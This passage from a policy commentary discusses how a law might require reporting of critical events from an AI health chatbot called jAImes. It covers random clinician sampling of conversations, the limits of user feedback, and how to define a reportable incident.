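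Such a duty would also have a more basic weakness, because operators can report only what they notice. Without its random sample, the jAImes team would have had five critical events to report instead of nine. A company that looks harder for critical events will appear more dangerous than one that doesn't, and may face more penalties. To prevent this, the law could require clinicians to read a random sample of at least a minimum size, and require companies to publish the number of conversations read beside the number of critical events.

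HSSIB rightly wants patients to have easy ways to raise concerns, but an evaluation can't rely on user complaints alone, because people often can't tell that an answer is wrong. Users left feedback in 267 jAImes conversations, and it was entirely positive in 239.

Lawmakers would also have to define an incident. If the definition required proof of injury, an anonymous service would almost never have to report anything. A failure to respond to a suicidal user should therefore be reportable even if nobody knows the outcome. Companies could report less serious errors as a monthly total.
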